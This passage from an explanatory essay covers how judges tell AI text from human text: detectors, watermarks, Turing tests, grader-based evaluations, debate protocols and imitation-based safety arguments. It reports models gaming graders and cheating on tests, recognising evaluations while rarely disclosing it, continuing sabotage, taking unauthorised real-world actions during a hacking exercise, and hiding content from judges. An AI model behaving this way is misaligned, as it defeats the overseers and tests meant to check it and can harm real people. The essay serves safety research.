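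Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as models improve, because better models should produce text closer to human text. As evidence, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with the web pages it was meant to imitate. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups to estimate the distance between the models' text and the web pages, and found that it shrank as the models grew. But sorting words into groups can hide differences, and GPT-2 had only next-token training. The training that turns a model into a chatbot tends to move its text away from what people write (see the third section), so a more capable chatbot may be no harder to detect.

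### Many samples from one source

Sadasivan's limit applies to one text at a time, but a judge who suspects a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the distance between batches of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, unless the two sources are identical. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), discusses both results. The two are compatible because Sadasivan's limit still holds for a batch if δ is the distance between batches.

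Suppose that a judge says "machine" on 60% of a program's documents and 50% of a person's. The judge now reads n documents that all come from one unknown source, and decides that the source is a machine if more than 55% of them looked machine-written. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of being wrong about either source is at most

$$e^{-2n(0.05)^2}$$

This falls to 1% at about 920 documents, which is enough for any two rates that differ by 10 percentage points. For rates of 60% and 50%, about 530 documents are enough.

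If the rates differed by 0.05, the guarantee would take four times as many documents, in line with the 1/δ² in Chakraborty's formula. Some differences are much easier to find. If a program uses a phrase in a tenth of its documents and people never use it, the distance is again 0.1, but a judge who knows the phrase needs only 44 documents, because the program has less than a 1% chance of omitting it from all of them.

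The argument doesn't help a teacher who has only one essay. It also assumes that the documents are independent. Posts on the same topic tend to share quirks, so each adds less information, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the judge then needs more of them.

In tests on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with GPT-2 passages as the machine text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so the way the pairs were built may have made the task easier. In other experiments, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the passages got longer.

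More samples can amplify a judge's advantage but can't create one. By the hybrid argument from the first section, if no judge of a certain size has an advantage above ε on one text, then no somewhat smaller judge has an advantage above nε on n texts. The judge must be smaller because the proof turns it into a one-text judge that also stores the other n − 1 texts. If ε is 10⁻¹², even a million texts give an advantage of at most one in a million. Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that detection is possible whenever the two sources differ at all holds only for judges with unlimited computing power.

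### Watermarks and secret keys

A developer can make its model's text easier to detect by adding a *watermark*, a hidden signal that a program with a secret key can find. In one well-known method, the key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours the green ones. This changes how often the model uses certain words, so someone without the key could in principle detect the watermark.

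*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that can be detected only with a secret key. Suppose that the model writes in bits and gives the next bit a 60% chance of being 1. The computer normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if the number is below 0.6. The watermarking scheme instead computes the number from the secret key, using a pseudorandom function. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so the text looks like the model's ordinary output.

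Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the 1s in the text go with low numbers. One simple test is to predict a 1 whenever the number is below 0.5. If every bit had a 60% chance of being 1, this prediction would fail only when the number was between 0.5 and 0.6, so the key holder would expect about 90 matches in 100 watermarked bits. In 100 bits of text that a person wrote, they would expect about 50. The test doesn't require the prompt or the model's probabilities.

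The numbers must also change from one answer to the next, or a user who repeated a prompt would notice that the answers were too similar. The model therefore begins each answer with ordinary random choices. Once the answer contains enough of them, the program feeds that part of the text into the pseudorandom function along with the key. A short or predictable answer, such as the name of a capital city, can't carry a watermark because the model has almost no choices to make.

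Christ and colleagues prove, assuming that one-way functions exist, that no efficient judge without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even by choosing prompts and studying the answers. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that several of the best-known watermarks, including one by Scott Aaronson, don't meet this strict standard. Christ and colleagues also prove that their detector will almost never flag text written without the key. They consider this essential because other detectors have led to false accusations against students, and wrongly flag the work of non-native writers of English more often.

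To detect a watermark, the key holder needs a short string of bits that others lack, but no more computing power than they have. The key would work even if the model's own probabilities matched those of human writers exactly. So detecting a watermark shows where a text came from, but not that the model's predictions about people are wrong.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a watermark that is deliberately too weak to identify any one text reliably, but can be used to estimate how common machine text is in a large collection. Suppose a detector flags 52% of watermarked texts and 50% of others. Its result for a single text is very weak evidence of whether that text is watermarked. With a million texts, though, the share flagged is enough to estimate the proportion that are watermarked to within about five percentage points.

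### People as judges

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported two experiments that followed Turing's original three-player design. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned.

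Some models received only a short prompt that gave some background and told them to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also received a *persona*, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, for comparison. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives these results for 1,023 games.

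| Machine | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Overall, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. The model fooled them but was still distinguishable from a person, since otherwise they would have chosen it about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the real person in 73% of these games. The model's messages must therefore have differed from people's in ways that interrogators noticed and took as signs of a human.

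By this standard Llama came closer to a match, though a rate near 50% isn't conclusive either. Some interrogators might interpret a difference correctly and others backwards, so their verdicts cancel out. The samples are also small. The undergraduates' 45% comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 55%.

Most interrogators didn't ask difficult questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because both topics are so common in the models' training data. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its instructions. But few tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

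The models also passed in longer conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment using Llama and the newer GPT-5, with 205 new participants and 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. The typical conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the first experiments.

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, judges would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast and not his criterion for passing. As a criterion it would be lenient, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right only 77% of the time even with ELIZA.

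*Who are you?* also describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of those against a model, so they must have been right about human partners more than 68% of the time. They therefore labelled 60% of the models and fewer than 32% of the people as machines, an advantage of more than 0.28.

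*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would have more trouble passing as a Finn, in Finnish. In 36 games, 17 of the judges' final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

Judges seem to do better when they can hear the speaker. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged whether a person or a model had written a justification for a moral or everyday choice. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and their guesses were influenced by length, typing errors and the use of "I".

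### Programs as judges

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine judges on a much larger scale. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language: describing a picture, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and conversation. The other three were naming the main colour in a scene, naming three objects in it, and looking at a picture. For the last task, the researchers tracked people's eyes, and the AI systems generated sequences of places to look. The researchers then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

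People had trouble with many of these tasks, but simple classifiers trained on human and machine responses did better on most of them. The biggest contrast reported in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* was in word association, where a classifier identified 91% of the machine responses and people identified 47%. We can't calculate the judges' advantages from these figures because they cover only the machine responses. Still, the contrast suggests that the machine responses contained a regularity that people couldn't see.

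A plausible explanation is that each response looks natural by itself. If a model responds to "doctor" with "nurse" much more often than people do, a human judge who sees one "nurse" has no reason to be suspicious. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled responses can learn how often each source gives each word.

General-purpose chatbots, which haven't had this training, are often poor judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models correctly classified 45% of spoken dialogues on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, well below the human judges. Several of the nine labelled almost every dialogue as human. A judge's accuracy seems to depend more on whether it has learned from examples of both people and machines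 than on whether it is itself a person or a machine.

Programs that detect machine text also vary widely in accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues tested some on human-written news articles and passages by Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human articles and measured how much of the machine text it detected.

| Method | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|
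| Flag text that a language model finds very predictable | 99% |
| Check for a watermark | 99% |
| Four classifiers trained to detect machine text | 46% to 77% |
| Four versions of DetectGPT, which checks whether small changes make the text less predictable | 5% to 61% |

These detectors and the model are now several years old. The results show that one judge can do much worse than another on the same texts. The most successful method that didn't rely on a watermark was one of the simplest and needed no labelled training examples. It worked because the model's passages were much more predictable than the journalists' articles.

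Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, through a detector that has this rate and catches 65% of machine text. The detector will flag about 65 machine-written essays and nine human-written ones, so about one accusation in eight will be false. If only ten of the essays are machine-written, it will flag six or seven of them and about ten human-written ones, so most of the accusations will be false.

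### Judges who can ask questions

Unlike a detector, which has to work with the text it is given, an interrogator in a Turing test can choose what to ask. In *Generalizing GANs* (2017), Groß, Gu and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained small neural networks as judges against models built to imitate a real system. Some judges could interact with the system they were judging, while others could only watch.

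The first system was a simulated animal with four hidden states, each with its own speed. The animal moved between states in response to a signal that was either low or high. To reach the higher states, it needed the signal to switch as soon as it entered each new state; otherwise it fell back. Active judges could control the signal, but passive judges only watched as it switched at random, on average one step in ten, so it changed at the right moment only a tenth of the time. Passive judges therefore saw little of the higher states and couldn't penalize models that got them wrong. Only the competition with active judges produced models that were accurate in every respect.

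The judge had to react to what it saw, because no fixed list of signals would have solved the problem. A trial had 100 steps, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the useful ones depended on the animal's partly random behaviour. Similarly, the best follow-up question in a conversation depends on the last answer.

In the second experiment, the judge drove a small simulated robot among obstacles and used readings from its eight distance sensors to decide whether the sensors were in their true positions or in positions a model had estimated. Trained judges were right in 69.45% of 2,000 trials when they controlled the robot. The same judges were right in 58.60% of new trials in which the robot repeated recorded movements instead of responding to its sensors. Because half the trials used the true positions, these figures correspond to advantages of 0.39 and 0.17.

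This comparison is a little unfair to passive judging, because the judges had trained with control of the robot and then lost it. But Groß and colleagues also trained judges that never had control, and the models that competed against them were less accurate about where the sensors pointed.

Asking questions helps most against imitators like the chess models in the fifth section, whose mistakes were in positions that rarely came up in ordinary play. It may not help if the judge's questions don't expose the imitator's mistakes.

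*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games to automated judges, which have to identify the human witness in each pair. These judges can read more carefully than the original interrogators, but they can't follow up an odd answer or ask about anything the interrogators didn't.

### What a verdict implies about the model

If a judge without a key reliably detects an imitator, the imitator's output differs statistically from people's. The statistical distance between the two is at least as large as the judge's advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. The predictability test flagged 99% of Llama-2's passages and 1% of the journalists' articles, so the distance between them was at least 0.98.

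Whether judges detect a model is weak evidence of whether it keeps track of what people know and want. A model could do this perfectly and judges could still detect it because it never makes a typing error. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time without a persona and 73% of the time with one, although its weights, and so its stored knowledge of people, were the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that follows a few simple rules, although GPT-4o can surely predict what people write far better.

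When judges fail to detect an imitator, the value of that result depends on what they tried. In the word association task, people missed most of the machine responses, but a simple classifier could tell those responses from human ones, so missing them was poor evidence that they were human-like. A failed detection is evidence of state recovery only if the judge asked questions that an imitator would get wrong after losing track of the situation.

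A judge could mention that Anna moved the keys from a drawer to her coat while Ben was out, talk about something else for ten minutes, and then ask where Ben will look for them. A model might have been trained on this puzzle, but the judge can keep inventing versions with more people and more moves, choosing each one in response to the last answer. To keep answering as people do, an imitator would have to treat two conversations differently when they left Ben with different beliefs, at least in the kinds of situation the judge could think of. It might still work out Ben's beliefs by steps quite unlike a person's.

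Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, so the models' success is mainly evidence that they can make convincing small talk.

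## What does passing a judge-based evaluation establish?

Developers use judges not only in Turing tests but also in the *evaluations* they run before releasing a model. Human raters choose the better of two answers, a second model grades essays, or a program compares answers with a key. The judge checks whether the output has some property of good human work, such as being correct, polite or harmless. A pass means the judge found no important difference from good human work, so its value depends on the judge, the choice of inputs and the number of inputs.

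### What a pass allows us to conclude

Suppose a judge accepts 93% of 1,000 expert answers and 92% of 1,000 model answers. The observed difference is one percentage point, but with samples of this size the true difference could easily be three. The model therefore passes if we tolerate a difference of five points, but not if we tolerate only two. Measuring the difference to within half a point would take about 21,000 answers from each source.

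We can conclude only that this judge accepts the model's answers to questions like these about as often as it accepts the experts' answers. Another judge might reject nearly all of the model's answers. The result is also an average, so it can hide complete failure on an uncommon topic such as tax.

Most evaluations are also one-sided. A model passes easily if the judge accepts 99% of its answers, even though this unusually high rate makes it easier to distinguish from the experts.

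Some judges can check directly whether an answer is correct. Cao and Vempala mention puzzles in which a solver has to find values that make a long logical formula true. Finding them may be infeasible, but a short program can check them, and a solution that passes is correct whatever produced it. No such program exists for most of what we want from a model, so the judge has to rely on signs that usually accompany good work.

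### Behaviour too rare to see

Imagine a model that behaves exactly like a careful person, except that once in a million tasks it deletes the user's files. No judge who sees one task can have an advantage above 0.000001. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, we need n representative tasks, where

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n \ge 0.95$$

If a model completes about three million test tasks without deleting anyone's files, we can be 95% confident only that it deletes files in fewer than one in a million tasks. At that rate, a model doing a billion tasks a day would delete someone's files about a thousand times a day.

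The judge also has to recognise the behaviour. A judge who notices only half of the cases needs six million tasks. A judge who wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks will raise about 3,000 false alarms for every three real cases, and someone has to check each one.

A tiny advantage doesn't imply tiny harm, because all differences count equally towards advantage. A misplaced comma in one task out of a million would increase the advantage as much as the deleted files would.

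### Training against the judge

A judge's verdict is most informative when the model has had no chance to adapt to the judge. Suppose such a model's answers are 60% correct, 5% polished errors that sound right, and 35% clumsy errors. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 95% of the polished errors and 10% of the clumsy ones. Of the answers the judge accepts, 87% are correct, so acceptance is a useful sign of correctness.

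Now the developers train the model to give answers this judge accepts. As with the corrections in the third section, we can represent training by multiplying each answer's probability by an exponential factor, here e^(βs), where s is the judge's acceptance rate for that kind of answer and β is the strength of the training.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
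|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 89% |
| 50 | 93% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 7% |

At first the model mostly drops its clumsy errors, so approval and accuracy rise together. After that it replaces correct answers with polished errors, which the judge approves slightly more often. The approval rate never falls, so a developer tracking only that rate would think the model was steadily improving. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the model close to its starting point and by testing it with judges not used in training. Minimising log loss on human text doesn't cause this problem, because a model that favoured errors people rarely make would predict the text worse.

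There are signs that models take their graders into account. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though the effects on its behaviour seemed modest. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts during tests and reasoned about "what the grader wants". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating on its tests. When a configuration mistake made a hacking exercise impossible, one model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

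### Judges who are swayed by style

In 2023 many developers trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 paid raters compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. A perfect copy of ChatGPT would get the same result if raters called 40% of the pairs equal and split evenly on the rest.

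On benchmarks with answer keys, however, broad training on ChatGPT's conversations made the models no better at factual questions, programming or general knowledge, and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers asked how one machine learning method improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could miss such errors. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the raters'.

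The raters judged the imitators' style correctly but misjudged nearly everything else about them. The imitators could learn facts that their training data covered. Training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions.

These models are long out of date, but style still influences judges. In the Turing tests described in the last section, giving GPT-4.5 a persona was enough to roughly double how often interrogators took it for the human. Replacing human judges with a scoring model may not help, because a model trained on human preferences can learn the raters' weaknesses as well as their standards.

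### Tests written for people

An exam has an answer key, so style matters less, but it covers only a tiny part of its subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we trust exams even so because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

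They call such a set of questions a *keystone*. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible example as right or wrong, and let f* be the correct one. If H is the set of all interpretations that people might have, a keystone S is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f\in H \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

The guarantee covers only interpretations in H. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. It would be enough for every misunderstanding a model might have to be one that people also have. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*.

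"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

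Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In a broader test, models graded their own answers to questions related to ones they had got right. o3-mini's grades were inconsistent with its own answers 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Each inconsistency shows a mistake in either the answer or the grading.

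The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. It gives examples of errors that people who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make, but students often recite a definition and then misapply it. The error rates may also be much lower in current models. But the argument about validity doesn't depend on the rates. A score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions predicts about 95% on other questions from the same exam. Whether it predicts anything about using the concept at work depends on how models misunderstand, which we can't learn from exam scores alone.

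### When the model recognises the test

The model under test can also act as a judge, one that tries to tell tests from real use. If it succeeds, it can behave differently in the two. Let a be the largest advantage that any judge of about the model's size has at this task. For any behaviour that a simple program can recognise,

$$\big|\Pr(\text{behaviour in tests})-\Pr(\text{behaviour in real use})\big|\le a$$

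This holds because we could build a judge that runs the model on an input and labels the input a test if the behaviour appears. If a were 0.02, a model that misbehaved in 1% of tests would misbehave in at most 3% of real tasks. The inequality gives only an upper bound, since a model can distinguish every test from a real task and still behave the same in both.

Recent models recognise many tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluations could largely be distinguished from real use using Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations.

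Newer models seem even more likely to consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) draws on AISI's tests of unreleased models. A Chinese news story about that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that in 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure alone doesn't give us the model's advantage, because we would also need to know how often it does so in real use.

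Anthropic has also looked for cases where awareness of being tested affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

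The best evidence on that question comes from experiments that change the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly assistance with misuse. Hobbhahn likewise reports that removing awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces such behaviour. So tests probably make these models look somewhat safer than they are. A less worrying possibility is that recognising a possible test is part of how a model detects suspicious requests, in which case it would respond just as cautiously to similar requests in real use.

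### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can try to lower the model's advantage by making tests more varied and more like real use. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model often said that it was being tested, and because the suite consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios, Anthropic expected it to recognise the other versions as tests even when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

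Realistic tests also carry risks. In a hacking exercise at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

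This incident shows the opposite error from the one evaluators usually fear. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that misbehaves whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it can mistake real situations for simulations.

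Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better in these investigations. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being tested, and these explanations lead to different predictions about real use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

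### Harder inputs and access to internals

Well-chosen inputs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the model that deletes files once in a million tasks does so only when a disk is nearly full, which happens in one task out of 10,000. It then deletes files in 1% of those tasks, so about 300 tests with a nearly full disk give the same 95% chance of catching it as three million ordinary tests. To choose those tests, the evaluator has to think of nearly full disks or use a search like the one that found illegal chess moves in nearly every game.

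For example, AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research by any of the models it tested. It then had the models continue work in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Both results are informative, but we can't turn the 7% into a rate for ordinary use without knowing how often a model would be given such work.

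Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that better models will probably also be better at concealing that they recognise a test. If a model recognises most tests but rarely says so, a judge who reads only the text will miss this, but access to the model's activations may reveal it. However, as the fifth section showed, a decoder can find information that plays no part in the model's decisions. Suppressing the representation and checking whether behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, therefore provides stronger evidence than decoding alone, though only for representations that researchers know how to find.

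### Debate between models

Some answers are too long or technical for a human judge to check, even with access to the model's internals. In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer and another attacks it. If the answer is a large program, the attacker might object to one function, then to one step in that function, until the dispute is about something a person can check in a minute.

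*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of debate. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number, the product of two secret primes, isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the range from 2 to its square root into ten parts, and claims of each part that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent knows from the test that one is false but can't tell which, and so loses under rules that require an objection to a specific claim.

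In the new protocol, the opponent only has to give probabilities. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into parts, and scores if Bob's estimates for the parts show that she was right about the direction of his error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

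Bob can now say that exactly one of his claims about the ten ranges is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies that the number is certainly not prime, but it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

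In this game, Bob is the imitator, the true answers are the source he imitates, and Alice is the judge. Bob doesn't need to know which claim is false, as long as Alice can't tell his answers from true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities, much like the corrections to the imitator in the second section. Nobody can run this procedure because it uses the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

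An honest Alice faces a different problem. Bob can attack a correct argument by giving many of its claims slightly low probabilities, so the protocol protects her only if the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. Suppose that eight of twelve studies favour a drug. At least two of the eight must be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with twelve steps that all have to be right, ρ is 12. (The July 2026 version of the paper uses this definition to correct an error in the original main theorem.)

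If Alice can answer every claim in a stable argument, she can earn an average of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where d is the number of times the argument gets broken up. For any Alice, there is also a Bob who holds her average to at most her chance of being right times that amount, plus a tolerance η. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest Alice earns at least 1/256, and an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256 + η. Honesty therefore pays better as long as η is below about 0.0008.

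The dependence on bounded opponents is one-sided. An honest Alice is safe against a Bob of any size, but only a Bob with more computing power than a dishonest Alice can restrain her. Bob's size may have to grow in proportion to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where q is the number of claims per round, n is the length of the question in bits, and each step may consult Alice. With twelve claims, three rounds and η = 0.0004, this is nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ times n, apart from a constant, although the whole argument has only 1,728 smallest claims. Since η has to shrink as the argument gets deeper, the formula promises savings over checking everything only when ρ² is less than q and the argument is very deep. A trained Bob might need far less than this upper bound, but there are no experiments yet to show it.

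Bob must also be able to consult the Alice he faces. If she gains computing power or information after his training, she may find errors in his probabilities that the old Alice couldn't, and the guarantee no longer applies. This is the problem of the slightly stronger judge from the second section, except that here the judge is the system we are trying to keep honest.

The guarantee also concerns average scores over many questions, so the verdict in any single debate may be wrong. Because the last round depends on human judgement, debate doesn't remove people's systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem open, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of claims.

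## Is an imitator safe if no judge can tell it from a human?

In debate, a judge has to check the answers that AI systems give. Developers could instead build a system that imitates a trusted person, and rely on that person's good behaviour. This would be safe, the argument goes, because people do not do a certain catastrophic thing, X, and an imitator that did X would be easy to tell from a person. An imitator that no judge can tell from a person would therefore not do X.

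### From indistinguishable to safe

The argument follows from the definition of advantage. Consider a judge who says "machine" whenever a sample contains X. If no judge in some class has an advantage above ε, and this judge belongs to the class, then

$$\Pr(\text{imitator does X}) \le \Pr(\text{person does X}) + \varepsilon$$

This holds however the imitator works internally. The imitator only has to match humans on how often X happens in the kinds of situation the samples come from, not in every statistical respect.

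An ε of 0.01 would be impressive in a Turing test, but the imitator could still cause a catastrophe in 1% of samples. As the example of the deleted files showed, ordinary testing can't establish that ε is small enough for safety. In practice, the argument also needs a reason to expect training to produce an imitator that avoids X.

The class must also contain a judge who recognises X in time. Even a simple judge could see that it would be out of character for someone who works at an AI laboratory to try to seize it by force. A takeover through many harmless-looking changes to the laboratory's software would be much harder to spot. A judge with access to the imitator's internals might notice the plan, but noticing a plan may be harder than devising it, as the example of factoring suggests.

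### Christiano's three players

Paul Christiano developed a version of the argument in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He worried that an AI system with uneven abilities could manipulate a person but not imitate one. His solution was for the person to make the imitation easier.

Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, both attempt a task such as writing a clear explanation. Eva, another AI system, guesses who produced which attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while always completing the task. For example, if Arthur can't write long, coherent sentences, Hugh will write short ones.

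Suppose Arthur still fails at the task when the game settles down. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two apart. This means that neither has found a way of doing the task that looks like the other's work. If either had, Arthur would learn the task. The method therefore reaches only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

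After training, Arthur usually acts without supervision. Now and then the system pauses before carrying out Arthur's action, and Hugh proposes his own without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses who proposed which action. Arthur gains a point if she is wrong and loses one if she is right, and he always acts as if this check were about to happen.

Nobody in the game gets a reward for changing the world, which removes one motive for a carefully planned catastrophe. Since Hugh would almost never choose a catastrophic action, Eva can treat such an action as a sign of Arthur, and the system can refuse to carry it out. Both safeguards depend on Eva, who has to recognise the catastrophe from the proposed action. Christiano notes that experiments with GANs show that the two AI systems need to be roughly equally capable. An Arthur much more capable than Eva could satisfy her without resembling Hugh.

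### A judge or a log loss

Arthur learns by trying to fool a judge. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares this method with scoring the imitator by log loss, using the example of a person who always solves Sudoku puzzles. If the imitator can't solve them, a judge can catch it by checking the rows, columns and boxes, and the developers then know that it isn't good enough. But the judge misses differences that are hard to detect, even important ones. For example, the imitator might hide content in its output that no person would have put there.

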